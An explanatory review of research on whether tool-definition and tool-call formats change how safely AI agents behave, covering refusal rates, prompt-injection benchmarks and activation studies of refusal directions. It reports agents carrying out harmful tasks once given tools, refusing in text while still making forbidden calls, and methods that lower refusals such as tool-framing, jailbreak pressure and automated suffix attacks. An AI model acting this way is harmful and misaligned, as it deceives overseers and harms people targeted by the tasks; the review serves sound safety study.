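# Does the format in which tool calls are written change how safely AI agents behave?

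## What is a tool-call format, and where does the model meet it?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that can carry out actions, such as searching the web, sending an email or editing a file. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) states that the model itself "cannot act; it can only produce text". The surrounding software, or harness, holds the functions, passwords and network connections. When the model writes a request in a notation that the harness recognises, the harness runs the matching function and returns the output. The function is called a tool, and the written request is called a tool call.

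The notation differs from product to product. JSON, a general-purpose format for structured data, uses braces, quotation marks and named fields. XML puts each piece of data between an opening and a closing tag. Some agents write Python code instead, and some write plain text in a fixed pattern. Developers have good reason to compare these formats on accuracy and cost. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on a standard test of function calling in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* and found that 11 did at least as well with Python as with JSON. Format may also matter for safety. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tool Specifications Matter* that the JSON in which developers usually describe tools is a main reason models that refuse a harmful request in conversation carry it out as agents.

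### One tool, written several ways

Take a harmless tool, `get_weather`, which accepts a city and a temperature unit. The harness first places a tool definition in the model's context, the text that the model has in front of it when it starts to write. The definition gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Often it is a JSON schema, a JSON object that lists each argument and the type of value it takes:

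```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report current conditions in a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "where to look"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "description": "celsius or fahrenheit"}
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

Pan and colleagues compare definitions of this kind, which are schema-formatted, with flattened ones. Flattening turns the example into a short signature with a few plain lines under it:

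```
get_weather(city, unit)
  Report current conditions in a city.
  city: where to look
  unit: celsius or fahrenheit
```

This version drops the braces, the nesting, the `type` fields and the list of required arguments. A reader can still tell what the tool does and what each argument means, but not that `unit` is optional. The two versions therefore differ slightly in content, though the difference is trivial for a weather tool.

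With the definition in its context, and a user who wants to know the weather in Oslo, the model writes a call. In JSON it might be:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

In XML:

```xml
<call name="get_weather">
  <city>Oslo</city>
  <unit>celsius</unit>
</call>
```

And in Python style:

```python
get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="celsius")
```

A parser, the part of the harness that reads calls, extracts the same function name and the same two values from each. The harness runs the function and adds the result, say four degrees and rain, to the context as more text. The model then either answers the user or writes another call.

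The three calls differ most visibly in their delimiters, the characters that mark where a call starts and ends and separate its arguments. They also differ in escaping. A line break inside a JSON value must be written as a backslash followed by the letter n, whereas XML accepts the line break but needs special codes for ampersands and opening angle brackets. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini mistakenly put the backslash and the n into Python scripts that needed real line breaks. The scripts crashed, and the three models scored roughly 20 to 27 percentage points lower than they did with JSON. A smaller difference is in types, since JSON distinguishes the number 4 from the text "4", while an XML value is text until the harness converts it.

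A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the first token largely determines whether a call or a sentence follows. The JSON call above opens with a brace, the XML call with an angle bracket, and the Python call with the tool's name. A refusal usually opens with something like "I" or "Sorry". Many models also have a dedicated token that opens every call, and it differs between the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) measures a model's tendency to call a tool by comparing this token's score with the scores of all other possible first tokens. Some harnesses force a call regardless of this tendency.

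The format of a call doesn't change what the tool does, so an XML call and a JSON call can send the same email. Python is a partial exception, because "Python-style" can mean either a single call, as above, or a whole program with loops and variables. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both. When models could make only one call at a time, Python did about as well as JSON or better for most of them. When they could write whole programs, on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the strongest model (a late-2023 version of GPT-4) solved 74.4% with Python and 52.4% with JSON. A safety experiment that replaces JSON calls with full scripts therefore changes both the notation and how much the agent can do in one step.

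### Definitions, calls and results

A model meets tool-call formats in the tool definitions it reads before it acts, the calls it writes, and the results it reads afterwards. These three can use different formats. The template for the Qwen3.5 models, reproduced in *Reframe* (2026), presents definitions in JSON but contains an instruction to write calls in nested XML-style tags. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training another model family on all nine combinations of three definition formats and three call formats. AgentDojo, a security benchmark described below, converts tool results to YAML, an indented format with little punctuation, whatever the format of the calls.

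Format could affect safety in a different way at each of the three points. A definition is in the context while the model decides whether to help, and it may influence that decision without restricting what the model can write. The call format does restrict what the model can write, at least where the harness accepts no other format. A result often contains text from strangers, such as the body of an email or a product review, and its format could affect whether the model treats that text as information or as an instruction. An experiment at one point is therefore weak evidence about the other two. For example, finding that flattened definitions raise refusals would not show that XML calls do too. Researchers have studied definitions and results more thoroughly than the syntax of the call itself, so there is the least evidence about what most readers would take "tool-call format" to mean.

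### Native and prompted calling

A model's developer usually trains it on one or more tool-call formats. Native tool calling uses one of these formats, through the provider's interface or the model's own template. In prompted tool calling, the harness describes a different format in the prompt and parses calls from the model's ordinary text.

gptme's *Tool Formats*, the documentation of a command-line agent, describes a product that offers both. By default the model writes a block of text between rows of backticks, with the tool's name as a label. A second setting uses XML tags. The third is native: gptme sends JSON schemas to the provider and gets structured calls back. Providers can then apply constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing a token that would break the schema, and malformed calls largely disappear. The prompted formats are looser. In its XML setting gptme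 ignores blocks between backticks, so if a model slips back into writing them, the call never runs and no error appears. The agent has done nothing, though not out of caution.

For models with downloadable weights, the native format is defined in a chat template, a small script that turns a list of messages and tools into the single string of text the model reads. Developers give the template their tools as either JSON schemas or Python functions, according to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used software library. The template for *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a speech model, writes the schemas into the system prompt, the opening block of standing instructions. It also adds a pattern for calls and another for results.

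A template can change the format of a tool definition before it reaches the model. In Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, a guide to the company's open model, the developer writes a Python function that looks up a temperature, and a helper converts it to a JSON schema. The template then rewrites the schema in Gemma's own notation, which has unquoted field names and a special marker where JSON would have quotation marks, so the model never receives JSON. Experimenters who report that the tools were "in JSON" may therefore be describing what they supplied rather than what the model received.

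There are many formats partly because each developer trains its models on its own conventions, and harnesses have to handle the differences. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system that automates engineering simulations, reports that the Qwen 2.5-Coder models put their calls in the body of the reply, while a standard component of the LangChain agent library expected them in a separate field. The developers wrote a four-stage routine to recover the calls. Software for running models often ships with a different parser for each model, and *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that anyone comparing models hold the parser version constant and disclose it. Another reason for the variety is that JSON punctuation takes up tokens. On the tool collections in *K2-Horizon*, the same definitions were 18.5% shorter in Markdown, a light text notation, and 15.2%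 shorter in XML than in JSON.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that outside services use to list their tools for a harness, with a JSON schema for each tool's arguments. It governs the exchange between the service and the harness, but the harness or the chat template still determines the text that reaches the model.

With a command-line interface, the model writes the kind of command a person would type into a terminal, and the harness returns whatever the program prints. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for personal computers, gives the example `gh issue list --label critical`, which lists the urgent problems in a software project.

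### Refusal, over-compliance and injection

The simplest safety outcome is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Comparing it across formats is difficult because a model without tools may decline a request only because it lacks them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count such replies as refusals. When Gemma-4-12B was given harmless requests and no tools, 44.5% of its replies cited only a lack of the necessary tools or access. Counting these as refusals would make the model seem far more cautious without tools than with them, for a reason unrelated to safety.

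Over-compliance is carrying out a harmful request that the model should decline. An agent that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily over-complied, since it may try and fail, or write a call that the parser cannot read. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. Earlier work summarised in *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) attributes it to harmless requests superficially resembling dangerous ones. A format that made a model refuse more of everything would raise its refusal rate without improving its judgement, so an experiment needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

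*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the usual benchmark here, has 110 malicious tasks across 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, each paired with a harmless twin. For example, one malicious task is to find a passport forger on the dark web and place an order, and its twin is to report a lost passport to a consulate. Variants with less detail, or with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440. Pan and colleagues used an evaluation set of 176 harmful requests and 176 matched harmless ones. Many of these are variants of one another, so they cover far fewer than 176 separate scenarios. The benchmark scores how much of the harmful task the agent completes. It tracks refusals separately over the whole run, because an agent sometimes refuses only after using several tools.

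The remaining outcome is susceptibility to prompt injection, in which the user's request is innocent but an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and it depends on which attempts are counted. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) mainly reports successes as a share of valid outputs, meaning those the harness can read, and also gives the percentage of outputs that are valid. If 100 attacks produce 40 valid outputs and 10 successes, the success rate is 25% among valid outputs and 10% among all attempts.

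The benchmark pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test begins just after the tool has returned the reviews and measures what the agent does next.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead runs whole tasks in simulated email, messaging, travel and banking applications, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. The agent chooses its own calls over several steps, and a program then inspects the final state of the application to see, for example, whether money has left the account. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairings of user task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so success rates from different years may be based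 on different numbers of cases. In the original tests, Debenedetti and colleagues reached nine of the ten models through their providers' native tool-calling interfaces. Llama 3 70B had no built-in function calling and got a prompted format, so its scores reflect the format as well as the model.

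## How much does refusal fall when a model is given tools at all?

Many models refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out when they act as agents. The format of the tool calls may explain part of this, but so may the ability to act, which a chatbot lacks. To measure the effect of format, we first need to know how far refusal falls when a model gets tools in any format, and at which step it falls.

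### Adding tools one step at a time

Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven split the change from chatbot to agent into steps. They took the harmful requests in AgentHarm, left out those that hint at a particular tool, and gave the rest to eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the visible tools and a sentence attached to the request.

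In plain chat, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and the attached sentence was a request for an answer in English prose. To test agentic wording alone, the researchers changed the system prompt to describe an autonomous assistant that should act by issuing tool calls, but supplied no tools. Next, they showed the model seven generic tools, such as `send_email` and `transfer_funds`, plus the functions needed for the harmful task. They kept the request for prose, which conflicts with the system prompt's instruction to issue calls, so they ran this condition both with and without that instruction. Finally, they replaced the request for prose with an instruction to do the task by calling the tools.

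The refusal rates for three of the eight models were:

| Model | Plain chat | Agentic wording, no tools | Tools visible, no urging | Tools visible, with urging | Instruction to call tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The eight models look almost equally safe in chat, but their refusal rates end up as much as 68 percentage points apart. Total drops in refusal ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 points, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B showing the two largest.

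Agentic wording alone changed the refusal rate little, with effects ranging from a 2.4-point drop to an 8.2-point rise. Refusals became clearly more common in Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which refused least in chat. Making tools visible lowered refusal in every model, even though the models were still told to answer in prose. The drop was 6.4 to 38.9 points without a system prompt urging tool calls and 8.5 to 54.5 points with one. An instruction to call tools lowered refusal further, by an amount that varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B had already shown 88% of its total drop before that instruction, when tools were visible and the system prompt urged calls, compared with 35% for Qwen3-32B.

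The size of the visible-tools step is less certain than it looks, because the scoring method changes at the same point. In the two conditions without tools, another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. In the conditions with tools, a program searched the output for a call to one of the harmful task's functions. The program would miss harmful advice given in prose, so some compliance may have gone uncounted. Errors by the judge could have the opposite effect. When a second model re-judged 40 chat replies from each model, it agreed with the first judge on 95% of Gemma-4-12B's replies but only 67.5% of Ministral-3-8B's. The step from visible tools to an instruction to call them doesn't have this problem, since the same program scored both conditions.

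In plain chat, the models also refused between 23% (Ministral-3-8B) and 61% (gpt-oss-20b) of the harmless counterparts of AgentHarm's harmful requests, not counting replies that only cited missing tools. In chat, gpt-oss-20b refused 99.8% of the harmful requests partly because it refuses most requests that resemble them. Some of the drop in refusal when models are given tools may therefore be a drop in over-refusal.

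These rates come from single replies, with the models' extended reasoning switched off where possible. The models also worked through the tasks over several turns, this time including the requests that hint at a particular tool. On this full set, refusal rates over several turns differed from single-reply rates by 6.3 points on average, with no consistent direction. In seven of the eight models, runs that called the harmful function met between 69% and 89% of the benchmark's criteria on average. The eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, had the largest drop in refusals in the table but was not very good at carrying out the harmful tasks. Only 5.9% of the runs in which it called the harmful function met every criterion. It also refused 31.6% of requests over several turns, against 7.5% in a single reply.

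### Refusing in words while making the call

Rodríguez and colleagues compare a reply given without tools to a reply given with them. An agent can also produce text and tool calls in the same run, and the two may not match. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) counts these mismatches for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. The models had simulated tools that returned invented personal data. Most test requests used a known technique for getting past refusals, such as asking the model to play an evil confidant. The study has 17,420 runs, including 3,887 harmless controls.

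A run is "tool-call safe" if the model attempts no forbidden call, and a "GAP" case if the model attempts one but its final message refuses and contains none of the personal data. With a neutral system prompt, GAP cases ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21% for GPT-5.2. When the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, 219 of roughly 4,500 runs were still GAP cases.

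With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GAP cases made up 28% of all GPT-5.2's runs, but 79.3% (211 of 266) of the runs where it refused in its final text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they made up 7.2% of the runs with a text refusal. The 79.3% figure measures how unreliable GPT-5.2's refusals were under that prompt, not the chance that the model will misbehave.

GAP cases are also ambiguous. The researchers scored the last message, after all the calls had finished, so a model that fetches patient records, sees what they contain and then declines to pass them on counts the same as one that announces a refusal and acts anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, and argue that the query itself is the violation because in a real deployment it would already have reached the database. That is fair for patient records, but the count still combines two different failures, a refusal that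 comes late and a refusal that has no influence on the call.

Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tool-call safe in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this lead to tool avoidance, since Claude made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe in only 11% to 24%. Excluding the runs without calls probably overcorrects, because a model may refuse a harmful request by making no call, and those refusals are then left out of the comparison.

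A model can also respond harmfully without calling a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching it. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the requests, the lowest rate of the seven, but it often answered harmfully from memory instead. Counting those answers raised its share of harmful responses from 7.8% to 67.2%.

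Across the models that Nawal and colleagues tested, a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the tool calls made in response to harmful requests. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) ran 194,400 trials on 30 models in five languages, with workplace requests such as filtering out female job applicants. In 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the call was harmful and came with a refusal or an ethical objection. This category is hard to judge, and a human who checked a sample found that only two-thirds of the cases the automated judge had placed in it belonged there. In the same trials, replacing a system prompt that asked for ethical care with a neutral one raised harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%, so two studies with different system prompts can get very different rates from the same models.

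Neither *Mind the GAP* nor *Lumen-bench* has a condition without tools, so they can't show how much refusal falls when a model is given tools. They do show that what a model says can differ from what it does.

### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how models behave with and without tools, using 2,304 prompts in matched triples across finance, healthcare, education and law. Each triple has a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. The study used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe calls. For example, one rule flags a call if the field for an approval ticket is empty or contains something like "skip_approval", and another flags a request for protected health data. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

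Their main measure is conditioned divergence. It is the share of requests refused in chat for which the same model makes an unsafe call when it has tools:

$$\text{conditioned divergence} = \frac{\text{refused in chat and unsafe call with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, which gives 51.9%. The results for all five models, without the added pressure, were:

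| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, all harmful requests | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Jailbreak-style pressure raised the divergence to 65.7% in Qwen3-14B and 34.7% in Mistral-7B, left it unchanged in Llama-3.1-70B and Command R7B, and slightly lowered it in Gemma-3-27B. Most of the divergence therefore existed without any pressure.

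A model can have a positive conditioned divergence without doing more harm overall once it has tools, because the measure only counts changes in one direction. It includes requests that the model refused in chat and acted on with tools, but not requests that it accepted in chat and didn't act on with tools. Some divergence would appear even if tools had no net effect, because two differently worded versions of a request can get different answers. In the table, Command R7B failed to refuse 33.3% of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11.2% of them with tools. Unsafe calls were also rarer than failures to refuse in chat for Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-27B. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the two quantities aren't strictly comparable. A model that makes no call may still write something harmful, and Command R7B seldom called tools for any purpose.

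*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that, with models primed to act as agents, refusal rates fell by 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points when harmful requests were written as a series of tool operations instead of stated directly. The paper compares 1,040 pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm, with each pair expressing the same aim in both forms. Refusals fell from 85.2% to 45.0% in GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% in DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

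The drop for GPT-OSS-20b is about twice the 20.4 points that Rodríguez and colleagues found for the same model. The two studies used different requests, but their designs probably also contributed to the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues left the request unchanged, whereas tool-framing breaks it into pieces that may each look legitimate. An independent model judged 98.9% of the expanded pairs equivalent in meaning, but requests with the same meaning can differ in how obviously harmful they sound. The pattern across categories fits this explanation. Compliance rates were above 50% for fraud and discrimination, which can be divided into ordinary-looking operations, while refusals stayed high for hate speech, where the harm is in the words themselves.

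### What changes inside the model

A model could refuse less with tools because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, or because it detects the harm but complies anyway. Researchers can test this on open-weight models by reading their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reply begins. They averaged these over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

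$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

This is the refusal direction. For a new prompt with activations $x$, the number $x \cdot \hat r$ gives the strength of the signal along this direction. The name goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that removing such a direction suppresses a chat model's refusals and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

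Rodríguez and colleagues calculate the same contrast but call it a harm direction. They use "refusal direction" only for the difference between harmful requests that a model refused and those it carried out. Gupta and colleagues found that the two directions overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.86 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

Harmful requests can still be distinguished from harmless ones in a model's activations when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues took the harm direction from chat prompts and used it to sort tool prompts into harmful and harmless. They measured the result with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The scores ran from 0.758 in gpt-oss-20b to 0.913 in Qwen3-32B. The same directions scored 0.811 to 0.947 on chat prompts, so they work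 somewhat less well with tools, but the drop is far too small to explain a refusal rate that falls from 94% to 10%.

Tools did change how harmful a request had to register before the models refused it. The researchers plotted each harmful request's position on the harm direction against how often the model refused it. In chat, the models refused almost everything, including requests that registered as only mildly harmful. With tools, they rarely refused requests below a certain level and usually refused those above it. The level at which a model refused half the time with tools fell within the range of the harmful requests for all eight models. In chat, that level was below the entire range for five of them. Among the third of requests that registered as least harmful, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. The gap was smaller among the most harmful third, though it stayed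 large in Llama-3.1-8B.

The raised refusal threshold describes how models behave at a given level of internal harm signal. It doesn't identify which part of the network sets the threshold, and it is also affected by the difference in how chat replies and tool calls were scored. There is some evidence that the network's internal processing also differs between chat and tool use. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, the researchers found some neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in chat and others that contributed more with tools. Switching off the chat group weakened the signal in chat more than switching off the tool group did, and the reverse held with tools. The same test on attention heads, another component of the network, gave no consistent result.

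When a model still refuses a request with tools, an attack can also overcome that refusal more easily. For each model, Rodríguez and colleagues took 8 to 12 requests that it refused both in chat and with tools, and ran an automated attack that appends a string of text and improves it step by step. Within 40 steps, the attack overcame all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none in chat. It overcame 92% with tools and 8% in chat for Qwen3-32B, and 20% with tools and none in chat for Gemma-4-12B. The attack tried to produce a compliant opening phrase in chat and the harmful call itself with tools. These weren't equally hard to produce, but the gap is wide in most of the models.

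Gupta and colleagues went further and tried to restore the missing refusals. In four of their five models, the signal along the refusal direction was weaker with tools than in chat, and Llama-3.1-70B showed no change. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. They then overwrote the signal for each tool prompt with its value $a_{\text{chat}}$ from the matching chat prompt and left the rest of the activations alone:

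$$x' = x + (a_{\text{chat}} - x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The weaker signal seems to explain only some of the unsafe calls. The intervention prevented 13% of them in Llama-3.1-70B, 20% in Mistral-7B, 24% in Qwen3-14B and 34% in Command R7B. It prevented 90% in Gemma-3-27B, but that model had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the 300 prompts. When the intervention worked, it usually stopped the call altogether and seldom led the model to make a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The refusal direction seems to influence whether a model acts but to have little effect on what it does when it acts.

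The researchers may have restored the wrong signal. Removing the direction should make refusals rarer, and in chat it did so in Command R7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. But it raised the refusal rate from 78% to 94% in Qwen3-14B and from 66% to 100% in Gemma-3-27B. The weak result in Qwen3-14B might therefore come from a poorly chosen direction. Command R7B is the better test because only its direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves the model's answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. In that model, restoring the direction left two-thirds of the unsafe calls in place. Nawal and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between written refusal and tool calls. Pushing activations along a direction for written refusal changed how often models called a tool in four of seven cases, by varying amounts, sometimes raising the rate and sometimes lowering it.

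The weaker signal is also hard to interpret, because adding tools to a prompt shifts the activations in many directions at once. Rodríguez and colleagues compared the shift along the harm direction with the shifts along 400 random directions in each model. The harm shift ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles, so tools moved the harm signal about as much as they moved activations along a typical random direction. Gupta and colleagues interpret the drop as tools suppressing the refusal signal, but it could be a side effect of a very different prompt.

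### How much of the drop could be format?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of format. Adding tools introduces a particular notation, but it also gives the model a way to act, lengthens the prompt, and adds function names and descriptions to the context. In several studies, the request and the scoring change as well. Two further experiments hold more of these factors constant.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested models on identical prompts with and without tools. The task was to transfer money under rules that limited each transaction to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of ordinary cases and in 85% of cases where the prompt described the payment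 as an internal adjustment. The wording of the request can't explain this difference, but the scoring could, because the model was judged on its advice when it had no tools and on its transfers when it did. The results for Mistral 7B were less clear. With tools it broke no rules in the ordinary cases, and in the cases framed as emergencies its violation rate was 18% both with and without tools.

The scoring problem is smaller in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to do what a pickpocket in a photograph is doing. The tools only let the models examine the images by zooming in, reading text, labelling objects or running code. The same judge assessed the final answers with and without tools. All 11 models more often failed to refuse when they had tools, but the increases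 were modest, ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%) to 12.6 points for GLM-5V-Turbo (38.7% to 51.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.8% to 25.5%.

These effects may be so much smaller than those on AgentHarm for several reasons. The models are mostly larger and more capable, and both sides of the comparison are scored the same way. The tools also don't carry out the harm, which still depends on what the model writes, whereas a model in AgentHarm is given the function for the harmful step. The evidence doesn't show which of these reasons matters most, but it makes it hard to treat a figure like 84 points as the typical effect of having tools.

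Takehi and colleagues also tested whether their instructions explained the rise in failures. They ran five commercial models with and without tools, using both a minimal prompt and a structured one that described a cycle of reasoning and answering. Tools raised failures by 3.8 points under the minimal prompt and 4.2 under the structured one, while the structured prompt added at most 0.5. This is evidence against the layout of instructions as the main cause. It is little evidence about serialization format, because the two prompts differed in how much they told the model to do, not in whether a tool definition was in JSON or plain text.

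Their other tests point to the length of the interaction, since failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, even among requests that the model had refused without tools. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%), so the new information in the results wasn't responsible. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of the original request as tool output accumulates. This can't explain the AgentHarm result, where refusals fell in the first reply, but it is another way tools could lower refusal regardless of notation.

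The designs differ in what they change along with the tools:

| Study | What changes besides access to tools | How the two sides are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | System prompt and attached sentence, partly separated into steps | A judge reads chat replies; a program looks for harmful calls |
| Gupta and colleagues | Wording of the request; the tool versions name specific tools | A judge reads chat replies; fixed rules check the calls |
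| *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* | The request becomes a series of tool operations | Refusal rate on both sides |
| Yu and colleagues | Nothing in the prompt | Advice in text; attempted or completed transfers |
| Takehi and colleagues | Instructions on how to use the tools | The same judge reads the final answer |

Tools can also make models less helpful on harmless questions. *When Tools Get in the Way* reports that six models answered 98.2% of 500 easy questions correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when they could see a related but unnecessary tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it could identify an anemometer without tools, but when it could see a weather-lookup tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected.

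Both results would make sense if models treat the visible tools as a description of their job. They would then tend to refuse questions outside the tools' scope and comply with harmful requests that match an available function. No experiment here tests this explanation directly. If it is right, the content of the tool definitions may matter more than their format, because a plain-text list of functions describes a job as well as a JSON schema does.

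Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of definition format from the effect of making tools visible. The eight models may not have seen the same format. If the researchers passed the tools through each model's own chat template, Gemma 4 received them in its own notation, while other models received JSON. Gemma-4-12B also had the smallest total drop in refusal, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence that format matters. Separating the two effects requires giving one model the same tools twice and changing only how the definitions are written, as Pan and colleagues did.

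## Does a JSON schema lower refusals compared with a plain description of the same tools?

Pan and colleagues described the same tools to models as JSON schemas and as flattened text. The schemas made harmful and harmless requests less distinct in the activations of three open-weight models. In a separate test, four models judged whether requests were safe to carry out, and all four distinguished harmful from harmless requests better with flattened text. But flattening had mixed effects on refusals of harmful requests, which rose by 66 percentage points in one small model and fell by 9 in GPT-5.4-mini.

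### Changing the definitions one part at a time

The activation experiments start from 400 harmful requests in a safety-training dataset that Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *ToolSafety*. They built it by showing GPT-4o a tool's API format and three harmful topics, and having it write a request that suited the tool. Pan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make each request harmless with as few changes as possible, keeping the scenario and the tools. They used 280 of the 400 pairs to find each model's refusal direction and the other 120 to test it.

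The chat prompt contained only the model's default system prompt and the request. The agent prompt added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool definitions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests with the chat prompt and 3% with the agent prompt.

The researchers made the additions one at a time to find out which one mattered. They scored the test requests along the refusal direction from plain chat and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They also tested the definitions with the JSON removed but the words kept (flattening), and with the JSON kept but the words replaced by meaningless, pronounceable ones of about the same length.

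| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plain chat, padded to the length of an agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Chat plus role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| The same plus tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| The same plus schema-formatted definitions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| With flattened definitions instead | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
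| With schema-formatted nonsense instead | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The role description made little difference, and the tool-use instructions lowered the scores by 0.03 to 0.04. Adding schema-formatted definitions caused the largest drop in every model, lowering scores by a further 0.151 in Llama, 0.077 in Qwen and 0.070 in Mistral, an average of 0.099. Pan and colleagues give an average drop of 0.136 for the definitions, but they measure it from plain chat, so it includes the effect of the instructions.

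Comparing schema-formatted with flattened definitions isolates the effect of format almost completely, because the tools and their stated purposes stay the same. With flattened, plain-text definitions, all three models scored within 0.02 of their scores with no definitions in the prompt. JSON definitions lowered the score a lot in Llama and rather less in the other two models.

Replacing the real schemas with nonsense definitions tests whether their meaning matters. This raised the score by 0.036 in Llama and 0.012 in Mistral and lowered it by 0.016 in Qwen. With 120 pairs, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so these differences could easily be noise. This is some evidence against the idea that visible tools lower refusal by describing a job for the model to do, because the scores stayed low even when the definitions described no job. But the evidence concerns only the internal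 signal, since Pan and colleagues report no refusal rates for agents with nonsense definitions. They also didn't test flattened nonsense definitions, which would show whether meaning matters without the JSON.

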